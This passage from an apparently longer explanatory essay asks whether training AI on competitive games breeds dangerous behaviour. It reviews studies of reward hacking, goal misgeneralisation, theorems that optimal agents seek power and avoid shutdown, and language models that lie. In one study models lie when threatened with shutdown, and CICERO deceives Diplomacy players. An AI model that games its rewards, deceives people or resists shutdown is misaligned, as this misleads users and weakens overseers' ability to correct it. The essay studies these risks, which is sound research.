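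They repeated the training against this patched version and got a different attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

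Searching ahead gave KataGo only partial protection. Researchers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary beat the unpatched version in 97.3% of games. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of the time.

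The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

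Game theorists call this kind of weakness exploitability. It is the amount by which the best possible opponent does better against a given player than it would against perfect play:

exploitability = best opponent's average result − value of the game to that opponent

In Kuhn poker, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against perfect play, but can win 1/18 from a second player who never bluffs. That second player's exploitability is the difference between the two results, 1/18 − (−1/18) = 1/9. Nobody can calculate exploitability for Go, because there are too many positions, but any successful adversary gives a minimum value for it. A perfect player that took black and white equally often would win at least half its games against anyone, but KataGo with 4,096 visits won fewer than 3% of its games against this adversary.

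Idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, where exploitability is zero, so the result needs explaining. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest that self-play itself is probably the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself meets opponents that misjudge rings in the same way, so none of them exploits the mistake. This also bears on the argument that competition makes systems ever more cunning, because a system can learn from its rivals only about the weaknesses they know how to attack.

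KataGo's developers tried to repair the flaw in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against the new versions, except when they searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against these versions, and it won 47% of games using a slightly different ring when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

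Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. In one, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type was causing the problem. The table gives results for adversaries trained against each finished defence when the defending program used 65,536 visits.

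| Defence | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used some form of the ring. The defences made attacks harder. After the nine-round arms race, an adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained from an early starting point won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. But the defended programs still made mistakes that a human novice could learn to avoid. The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so later versions may do better.

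### Why the blind spot does not make such systems harmless

These results are good evidence that a system can win at Go without understanding it as a person does, but much weaker evidence that a system trained to win is safe. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before they did. A harmful system with a similar flaw could do damage for years before anyone found the flaw.

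People might hope to defend themselves against a dangerous system by finding and exploiting such flaws. The Go research is somewhat encouraging on this point. Training the ring adversary took only about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and once the trick was known, humans could use it against several other Go programs. But the researchers could practise against a copy of KataGo that did not change. Opponents of a dangerous system in the real world might have neither advantage.

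A blind spot can also cause harm. KataGo predicted a win with near certainty until just before it lost. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or driverless cars could have dire consequences. Such failures would be accidents rather than the result of deceit or greed, and they aren't specific to systems trained on games. Tseng and colleagues note that image classifiers and large language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them. If systems trained on other tasks have comparable blind spots, then blind spots are no reason to think game-trained AI is more or less dangerous than other AI.

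The adversary is perhaps the best reason not to assume that a shallow system is harmless. It too was trained on a game and rewarded for winning, and it had less understanding of Go than an amateur. Yet it found, without human teaching, a way to trap an opponent that no human could beat by ordinary play. That is evidence for the concern that training systems to win makes them good at exploiting others.

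### Elden Ring and the word "intelligence"

Togelius uses the video game Elden Ring to make an argument that applies to AI as a whole. The game takes up around 50 gigabytes, and no one fully understands how it works. It is full of violence, and its characters would willingly kill everyone. It also connects millions of computers, so players can leave each other messages and invade each other's worlds. Togelius asks why it would be ridiculous to fear that this software will take over the world, but reasonable to fear that some relative of GPT-4 or AlphaGo will.

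Togelius thinks the obvious reply, that Elden Ring is not intelligent, hides the gap in the argument. Someone observes that a system has one ability, such as writing good essays, and fears another, such as improving itself without limit. Calling both "intelligence" makes the second seem to follow from the first. He proposes dropping the word. Anyone who predicts disaster would then have to say which systems can improve themselves and by how much, which can trick people, which want anything at all, and how any of them would take over.

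Experience in the games industry gives some support to his suspicion of the word, because it suggests that people see intelligence in software on very little evidence. Playtesters at Bungie reported that enemies seemed more intelligent when the developers had only doubled their health, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams Part 1 The Lost Future of AI*. Dill had a similar experience with the strategy game Kohan 2, where reviewers praised clever behaviour that was a side effect of hidden cheats.

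The demand for specifics is fair, and it can be met. Ngo's argument is about artificial general intelligence, but its main steps don't depend on that term. They are claims about which habits training strengthens and whether retraining removes them, and researchers can investigate both. The first claim doesn't apply to the monsters in Elden Ring, because no reward shapes their behavior.

Togelius also relied on claims about the software of April 2023. He wrote that GPT-4, the image generator Stable Diffusion and AlphaGo had little in common beyond gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors. This is still true of those three systems, but it is now a weaker reason to doubt that "AI" can refer to one thing with many abilities, because the same Gemini model that ran the Minecraft agents also answers questions and writes code.

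He also said he knew of no AI system that had goals, could modify itself and could spread over the internet in any way that wasn't equally true of Elden Ring. This was fair in 2023 as a claim about all three traits together. A chatbot answered a question and stopped, although programmers were already experimenting with loops that let GPT-4 set its own next task. By late 2026, the part about goals is no longer true. Companies sell agents that work towards an assigned goal for hours, writing and running programs and using the internet. A person chooses the goal, but an agent pursuing it is already quite unlike a monster in a game choosing between two attacks.

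On self-improvement, Togelius granted that someone could set up a language model to train on its own output, but thought it very unclear how much that would improve it. The model that Li and colleagues trained has since got better at reasoning partly by playing against itself, although the researchers ran that training and the model did not decide to improve itself. As for spreading, an agent that can run commands on a networked computer has the technical means to copy files to another one, but this doesn't show whether agents do so without permission.

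Togelius answered the point about spreading by citing computer viruses, which have copied and altered themselves since the 1980s without causing much talk of the end of the world. But an agent that writes its own programs can sometimes work out a way past an obstacle its author did not foresee, which an ordinary virus can't do. His description of AlphaGo has held up best, because the program's objective is still to win at Go and it would be no more dangerous today than in 2016.

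How far the sceptics are right therefore depends on which software they mean. "Built to lose" describes the castle guard and Warcraft's armies well, but it is false of AlphaZero, KataGo and Sophy, whose developers rewarded them for winning. Those three are confined in that they can only make moves in a game. A language model that has practised bluffing for reward and now works as an agent is neither built to lose nor limited to game moves, and we can learn very little about it from Elden Ring.

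## The case that the reward matters and the game does not

A third view is that training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and that we can predict very little about that behaviour from knowing only that the task is a game. People who fear competitive games and people who dismiss game AI, by contrast, both treat playing a game as a special kind of training.

### One description for Pac-Man and programming

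RL researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

Repairing a program fits this description as well as playing Pac-Man does. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on 7,249 repair tasks, each based on a problem reported in real software.

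| Part | Pac-Man | Repairing a program |
|---|---|---|
| State | The positions of Pac-Man, the ghosts and the remaining dots | The files, source code and running processes |
| Action | Move up, down, left or right | Type a command, for example to edit a file or submit the repair |
| Transitions | How the ghosts move, and what happens when they catch Pac-Man | How the command changes the files and processes |
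| Reward | Points for eating dots and ghosts | 1 if the repaired program passes its tests, otherwise 0 |

In both cases, training searches for a policy π that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here t is the step number, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A maths problem also fits, as a single-step task in which the whole answer is the action.

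In practice, developers can train a model on games and other tasks in the same way. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of training tasks in which word games, maths, programming exercises and questions that call for a web search all share one interface. One command starts a task, and another submits an action and returns the next observation and the reward. The researchers trained models on all of these with the same learning algorithm.

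An AI can learn very different things from two tasks that share a format. If games are special, it must be because of their particular states, transitions and rewards.

### What an opponent adds

Many games include an adversary. If the adversary always plays by the same rules, as Pac-Man's ghosts do, its behaviour is part of the environment's transition probabilities. An adversary that learns changes those probabilities as it improves. This creates an autocurriculum, in which the task gets harder as the agent gets better. A fixed set of software tests, by contrast, gets no harder however often a model passes it.

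Hidden information is common outside games. Golubev and colleagues' model never sees the full state of the computer, only what its commands print on the screen. But the model has nothing to gain by misleading a file system, whereas a poker player can gain by misleading an opponent who wants to know a hidden card.

Relative scoring also turns up in ordinary training. Golubev and colleagues have the model attempt each repair ten times, and score each attempt against the group:

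advantage = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

If two attempts out of ten pass the tests, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so a pass counts for +2 and a failure for −0.5. If nine pass, a pass counts for only about +0.33. The attempts compete in a sense, but each runs on its own copy of the software and can't interfere with the others. So training can't reward spite the way it can when players are able to destroy each other's coins.

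An adversary, hidden information and relative scoring can all change what a system learns. But Sudoku is a game with none of them, and an auction for a broadcasting licence has all three. Anyone worried about these features should look for them directly, whether or not people call the task a game.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the most famous failure of a game-playing system. The failure is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

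In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players aim to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. Researchers who trained an RL system on the game assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

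Competition had little to do with the failure in CoastRunners, because the system abandoned the race against the other boats. Clark and Amodei blamed the general practice of rewarding something easy to measure instead of what the designer wants. A developer who rewards a model for passing tests takes the same risk, because the model can write code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers.

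One remedy they considered was to train a system on many similar games, so that it would infer that the point of a race is to finish, but they warned that this could backfire. A system that had played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road doesn't matter much where the stakes are higher. People who fear game training worry about bad habits like this carrying over from games. But this habit would come from the small penalty, and racing games with a heavy penalty would not teach it.

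### The agent that ran past the coin

The reward in CoastRunners was badly chosen. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a system can learn the wrong thing even when the reward is right.

Researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When they made the end wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right.

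The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. They suggest that it requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and another goal that correlates with the intended one during training but not later. Neither condition requires a game or an opponent. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different training method that produced an agent with the intended goal, even though the coin was always on the right while the agent was earning reward.

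Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to the hoarding that worries Ngo. An agent in a maze earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the test reversed that ratio, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It had learned a mild form of hoarding with no rival in the maze, which fits Ngo's own remark that a complex environment might have the same effect as opponents.

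The same kind of failure can occur without a game or RL. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the language model Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknowns, each showing a computer asking for both values and then giving the answer. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which had worked in every example.

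### Why so many of the famous failures come from games

Lists of misbehaving AI systems include many trained on games because researchers did much of their early RL work on games. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 90 of 100 RL projects use games, 10 use other tasks, and one in ten of each group goes wrong. A list of the failures will contain nine game projects and one other, which will look like strong evidence against games even though the two groups are equally risky. A fair comparison also requires the number of projects that went well, which such lists leave out.

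If this explanation is right, the lists should have changed as RL moved to other tasks, and they have. The early examples in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the boat, a simulated claw that only appeared to grasp a ball, and a simulated body that exploited a software bug to slide along instead of walking. Most of the recent examples are language models cheating on programming tasks and other tests. By then, developers were using RL on software tasks at a large scale. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes Qwen3-Coder, a model trained in 20,000 environments in parallel, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) covers more than 50 papers on designing rewards for such tasks.

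Some examples involve neither games nor RL. Rogero cites models that learned to spot pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more cases. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* lists the boat alongside universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants in order to look more selective.

The same caution applies to the newer lists. They are full of programming tasks because that is where developers now use RL, so they can't show that training on programming is more dangerous than training on games.

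There is also a theoretical reason to expect similar failures across tasks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues point out that working out what the grader (whatever scores the model's output) will score highly is a reliable way to earn almost any reward. They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one long RL run. The later versions more often chose what the grader would score highly over what humans had instructed.

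### Why keeping options open usually pays

Rewards can also favour behaviour more worrying than a boat going in circles. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that under certain conditions most rewards favour gathering resources or resisting being switched off.

Suppose a system can take one of two actions. The first leads to outcome A, and the second lets it choose later between B and C. We don't know the system's reward, so let the rewards for the three outcomes be independent draws from the same distribution. Each outcome then has a one-in-three chance of being the best. The first action is right only if A is the best, so the second is right two times in three. If the second action let the system choose among nine outcomes instead of two, it would be right nine times in ten.

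Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it as the average, across possible rewards, of the best result the system could get from its present position. If each outcome's reward is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a system that can reach only outcome A gets 1/2 on average, while one that can choose between B and C gets 2/3.

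The theorem does not require random rewards. Any three different numbers, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. A gets the largest number in two of them, and the second action is better in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for systems that maximise long-run average reward. If one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another set, at least as many rearrangements of any reward favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

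"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates its theorem with a version of Pac-Man that has the usual scoring removed. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game stays permanently in a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most rewards therefore make it best to avoid immediate death, including rewards unrelated to eating dots. A warehouse robot with an off switch is in much the same position, because being switched off would leave it with few options. The theorem depends on how the options are arranged, so it isn't specific to games.

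But a finding about "most rewards" may not apply to the reward a particular designer chose. Golubev and colleagues' programming agent ends each task by submitting its work, and loses reward if it takes too many steps. Suppose the penalty starts at 40 steps and grows steadily to a full point at 80. A successful repair then earns 1 at step 40 but only 0.5 at step 60, so this reward encourages the agent to stop. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say it isn't yet clear when a power-seeking system would take power away from others.

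### Do trained systems behave like this?

The theorem is about optimal policies, but real systems are rarely optimal. Turner has since argued that a trained system may not learn to pursue its reward at all. Its goals are also not a random sample of all possible goals, since developers train it towards the ones they want. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions how much such theorems reveal about the danger from AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that results resting on strong assumptions about an agent's goals or surroundings give only limited support to the idea that most agents would seek power. It adds that the idea should predict behaviour better where agents have a chance of gaining near-absolute power.

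*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addresses part of the objection by extending the result to many non-optimal ways of making decisions. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar address the role of training by considering every goal that would have produced the behaviour seen in training. For the CoinRun agent, these goals include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume the agent has learned one of these goals, each equally likely, and then put it in a completely new situation where it can either shut down or carry on.

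Suppose its goal makes shutting down the best choice. Shutdown pays only once, while the agent could return again and again to some other state, X. So the goal must give shutdown a higher reward than X. Now swap the two rewards. The new goal makes carrying on better than shutting down, and it fits the training equally well, because the agent never met either state in training. If there are n states like X, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. The share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is therefore at least

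n / (n + 1)

or 90% if n is 9. The proof also requires that the agent cares enough about later rewards and that no reward is negative.

The assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely is doubtful. Langosco and colleagues repeated their training from different random starting points, and the agents consistently learned to go right. If training favours some goals over others, we can't learn by counting goals whether training favours those that avoid shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar list equal likelihood among the assumptions they would like others to relax.

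Both proofs apply to any task with the right structure, so neither is a reason to single out games. But because of the weakness in the second proof, fears about game training could still be justified. If training does favour some goals, a long series of games in which only survivors score might favour survival more than a long series of programming exercises would.

### Whether competition makes bad habits more common

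People who fear competitive games can accept nearly all of this. Any training might produce deceit or hoarding, but competition might produce them more often, just as smoking makes lung cancer far more common even though people who have never smoked sometimes get it. The distinctive risk of games is how much more likely they make such behavior than other training does, so examples of other training going wrong can't show that this risk is zero.

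Soubki and colleagues found that training can spread a trait that merely accompanies success, which is a plausible mechanism here. Deceit often accompanies success when there is an opponent to fool.

The most direct evidence comes from sales and politics. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. They measured five kinds of bad behaviour in each model, and nine of the ten measurements increased after training, even though they had instructed the models to be truthful.

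Many of the increases were small in absolute terms. With one training method, the model Qwen misrepresented products in 1.43% of its pitches, up from 0.91%. Its pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.08% of the time, so the extra falsehoods brought almost no benefit. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate of false claims rose from 1.66% to 4.79% with another method. The other model, Llama, made fewer false claims in its posts after training. El and Zou compared each model only with its untrained self, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the change came from having a rival and how much from trying to please an audience.

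*Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents optimised only for victory became more deceptive without being told to deceive. Honest strategies could also win, but they needed much more forceful rhetoric. Merely telling a model that it is in a contest, however, seems to have little effect. *Lying to Win* (2026) tested three models on a game under different instructions. None of them lied when nothing was at stake, and telling them what counted as losing raised the rate of lying to 1.28% at most. When the instructions threatened shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 26.72% of the time and Qwen3 42%, while GPT-4o never lied. This experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show how models would behave after being rewarded for thousands of wins.

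Competition can also improve a model's behaviour. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained two language models against each other, one to write prompts that provoke harmful answers and the other to resist them while staying useful. The defender became both safer and more helpful, and the attacker became good enough for researchers to use it to test other models for weaknesses. Both models learned from the same contest, but with different rewards. A ban on training with games might have prevented the training that made the defender safer, while still letting developers train models on sales pitches, as El and Zou did.

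## What systems learn to do inside games

In several experiments besides the contest that Paulus and colleagues set up, researchers changed one feature of a game at a time, which allows a closer look at when play produces aggression or deceit.

Some of these experiments use reinforcement learning, which changes a network's weights, but many studies of language models involve no training. Researchers instead give a finished model a game to play, or let it rewrite its own instructions between rounds. A model that lies under those conditions could already lie before the game, so its lies don't show how extended training on games would change it.

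### Apples and wolves

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch on two games. In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they pick up. Apples grow back after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam, which earns no points but puts its rival out of the game for a while after two hits.

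The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer, and much less when apples were plentiful. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one apple appears every 10 steps and two agents share them equally, so each gets 0.05 apples a step. An agent that spends 5 steps hitting its rival gives up 0.25 apples. If the rival then disappears for 50 steps, the agent also gets the rival's share, which is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 apples. But if apples grow back faster than two agents can pick them, removing the rival gains nothing and the 5 steps are wasted. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards also fired more, since firing means fewer apples now but more later.

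Leibo and colleagues then paired agents trained where resources were scarce with agents trained where they were plentiful. The scores usually formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent did better by being aggressive, whatever the other did, but two aggressive agents did worse than two peaceful ones.

In the game Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the researchers raised the bonus for a joint capture or increased that distance. Some learned to meet first and then hunt, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

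Larger networks were more aggressive than smaller ones in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers think this is because larger networks are better at learning the harder behaviour in each game: hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting in a pair rather than alone in Wolfpack. So greater capability doesn't make agents more aggressive in general, at least in games this simple.

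*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) likens such agents to homo economicus, the perfectly self-interested person of economic theory. Researchers can also change the agents' goals. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), agents given an aversion to unequal outcomes cooperated better in such dilemmas.

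### Feints, forts and faults in the physics

Direct combat can produce behaviour closer to trickery. In OpenAI's 2017 project *Competitive Self Play*, simulated robots wrestled in a sumo ring. At first they earned rewards for standing up and staying near the centre, but the researchers gradually reduced these to zero, until only winning and losing counted. The robots learned to tackle, duck and fake.

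A fake works by making an opponent expect the wrong move, so it is a simple form of deception. But OpenAI also found that its agents were learning moves tailored to one opponent, which failed against others, so it had to train each agent against several opponents. Some apparent cunning in these matches may therefore be a trick that works on only one rival. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the wrestlers faked or how often faking helped.

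Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned 1 point for each moment they were all out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The agents earned nothing for touching boxes, but they learned a series of ways to use them.

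| Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Very few |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box | About 380 million |
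| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

The researchers had expected new strategies to stop emerging once the hiders locked the ramps away. A fault in the simulation let seekers surf on boxes. An agent could push itself along even with its feet off the ground, and if it was gripping the box beneath it, the box moved too. Hiders also found faults, and sometimes fled the play area behind a shield of boxes. OpenAI writes in its summary that agents quite often exploit an environment in ways its builders did not intend.

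The boat in CoastRunners exploited its game without a learning opponent, so rivalry isn't necessary for this behaviour. In hide-and-seek, though, rivalry rewarded the seekers for finding a fault, because the hiders had locked away the ramps the seekers had used to get in. No rule defined which movements were fair, and a child who found that boxes could fly would probably use them too.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the same kind of world without competition, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely seen. These agents moved boxes a lot when the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, and much less when it depended on everything the agents could observe. According to OpenAI, their movements seemed undirected, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. This is fairly good evidence that competition produced the skill of building. The agents' hiding is not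 evidence of a disposition to deceive, since hiding is the game's stated purpose.

The StarCraft program AlphaStar shows how developers can deliberately reward agents for exploiting weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a league of learning agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to beat everyone and most often played the opponents that beat them most. For example, if three old opponents beat a main agent in 60%, 30% and 10% of games, it would play them in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. Three "main exploiters" trained only against the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

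DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares an exploiter to a friend who practises with a player to expose that player's flaws. The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests the main agents were fixing their weaknesses. Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900 versions of its players, all with different weights.

StarCraft hides much of the map, which leaves plenty of room for deception, but neither account reports any. AlphaStar's agents first trained on human games, and in later training they lost reward when their choices strayed too far from what they had learned. If AlphaStar does feint, it may have learned this from people before it was trained with rewards.

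### Paying an agent to mislead

A better way to test whether agents learn deceit by playing to win is to train the same agents with and without a reward for deceiving. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, did this with Rescue the General, a game similar to social deduction games such as Werewolf and Among Us, in which some players hide their role and must lie to win. But players in Rescue the General can't speak, so they can mislead each other only by how they move and shoot.

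In the main version, four blue soldiers know where a general is and have to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general. A green lumberjack scores points by harvesting trees and gains nothing from either side winning. Only the red soldier can see which team the others belong to.

Half the training runs gave red an extra reward for misleading the others. The researchers calculated it from

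ρ = π_red(a) / [π_red(a) P(red) + π_green(a) P(green) + π_blue(a) P(blue)]

where π_red(a) is the probability that a red player would take action a in the situation, P(red) is the probability that an observer currently gives to the player being red, and likewise for the other colours. The factor ρ is what a rational observer would multiply P(red) by after seeing the action. Red's bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action lowers suspicion and negative when it raises it.

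Suppose an observer starts with a 1/6 chance that a player is red, 1/6 that it is green and 4/6 that it is blue. A red player would shoot in a certain direction half the time, and the others one time in ten. The bottom of the fraction comes to 1/6, so ρ is 0.5 ÷ 1/6 = 3. Shooting raises the suspicion from 1/6 to 1/2 and costs red about 1.1 points. Now suppose that green players would walk towards a nearby tree half the time, and red and blue players one time in ten. Then ρ is 0.6, so walking to the tree lowers the suspicion to 1/10 and earns red about 0.5. (In practice the agents had to estimate all these probabilities, and the researchers scaled the bonus down.)

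Red learned to deceive only when it received the bonus. When it did, the average probability that blue players gave to everyone's true role fell from 0.71 to 0.62. A blue player who relied only on team sizes would have scored 0.66. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that watching a deceptive red player was worse than watching nothing, but their margin of error of 0.08 is too wide to be sure. Deceit helped red only a little, improving its average score from −8.7 to −7.2 on a scale where a loss scores −10.

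Surprisingly, the green player became steadily more deceptive, although it had no reason to take sides and received no bonus. The researchers suspect that red was pretending to be green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green, so green had to disguise itself to survive. Blue players, who had to recognise their teammates to work together, learned to act openly.

Red, the player who seemed to need deceit most, didn't learn it from a competitive game with hidden roles. Deceit may have offered Red little advantage, or it may have been too hard to discover. A language model wouldn't have to discover deceit, because it has already read many examples of it.

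### The dispute over CICERO

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then all move at once. The rules don't require them to keep promises. Meta's Diplomacy team described the program CICERO in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022). In 40 online games against people, CICERO ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

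CICERO has two main parts. Its planning module learned through self-play, with a penalty for straying from the way people play. Its language model learned to write messages by imitating those in tens of thousands of human games, and it received the planned moves as input so that its messages would match them. The team did not reward the language model for winning, and aimed to make CICERO largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to.

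In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues argue that this aim failed. In one example, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea at England's expense. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany once England believed this. In another game, CICERO went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

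One of CICERO's developers had said that it never backstabbed anyone intentionally, because its messages always matched the moves it planned at the time, though its plans sometimes changed. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that it broke promises, but it fits the North Sea example poorly, because CICERO had made its agreement with Germany before it reassured England. A player can also mislead without misstating its next move, and checking messages against planned moves won't catch that.

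CICERO's excuse about a girlfriend is harder to explain as strategy, since it did not help France's position on the board. A language model that imitates human players will produce the excuses they make. Imitation may also explain some of CICERO's more useful falsehoods, because people who play Diplomacy often lie to each other. Finding out what self-play contributed would have required comparing CICERO's honesty with that of a version trained only by imitation, and Park and colleagues had no such comparison.

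### Ruthless adventures and practised impostors

A story-based game can reward bad conduct even if there is no rival to beat. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures. The player reads a scene, chooses from a list of actions and earns points for achievements. The researchers used GPT-4 to label the scenes so they could count how often a player lied, stole, hurt someone or gained power.

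The researchers used RL to train the weights of some agents to earn points, and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only written instructions. The RL agents tended to behave worse than a player that chose its actions at random, which served as a control by showing how much wrongdoing the stories would produce if the player had no aim. Penalising harmful choices or telling the language models to behave morally could improve conduct, though the agents then usually earned fewer points.

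These results are a warning about rewarding achievement without regard to how a player achieves it. They provide much less evidence about competition, since the characters in the stories follow a script and don't learn. Writers chose which acts the adventures would reward, and a good plot often rewards theft.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 language models play a text version of *Among Us*, a social deduction game in which impostors secretly kill their crewmates and must lie to avoid being voted off the ship. The models lied as impostors over many turns, even though the researchers had not trained any of them on the game or given them step-by-step instructions.

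Models whose general training included RL were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. This could mean that RL on ordinary tasks improves the skills needed to lie. It could also reflect other differences between newer and older models, which the experiment did not separate from the effect of RL.

The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on examples in which a model was told to pretend to be dishonest. The probes recognised deceptive statements in the game with scores above 0.95, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. So inside the network, lying in the game has something in common with dishonesty in other settings. But because the probes were trained on pretence, they may be detecting that a model is playing a part, as an impostor in the game does.

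### Training a language model to sway a vote

Researchers have to change a model's weights to see what training on such games does. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this with several small open models in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They first rewarded a model only for winning, with 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss. Other language models, whose weights were fixed, played the remaining roles.

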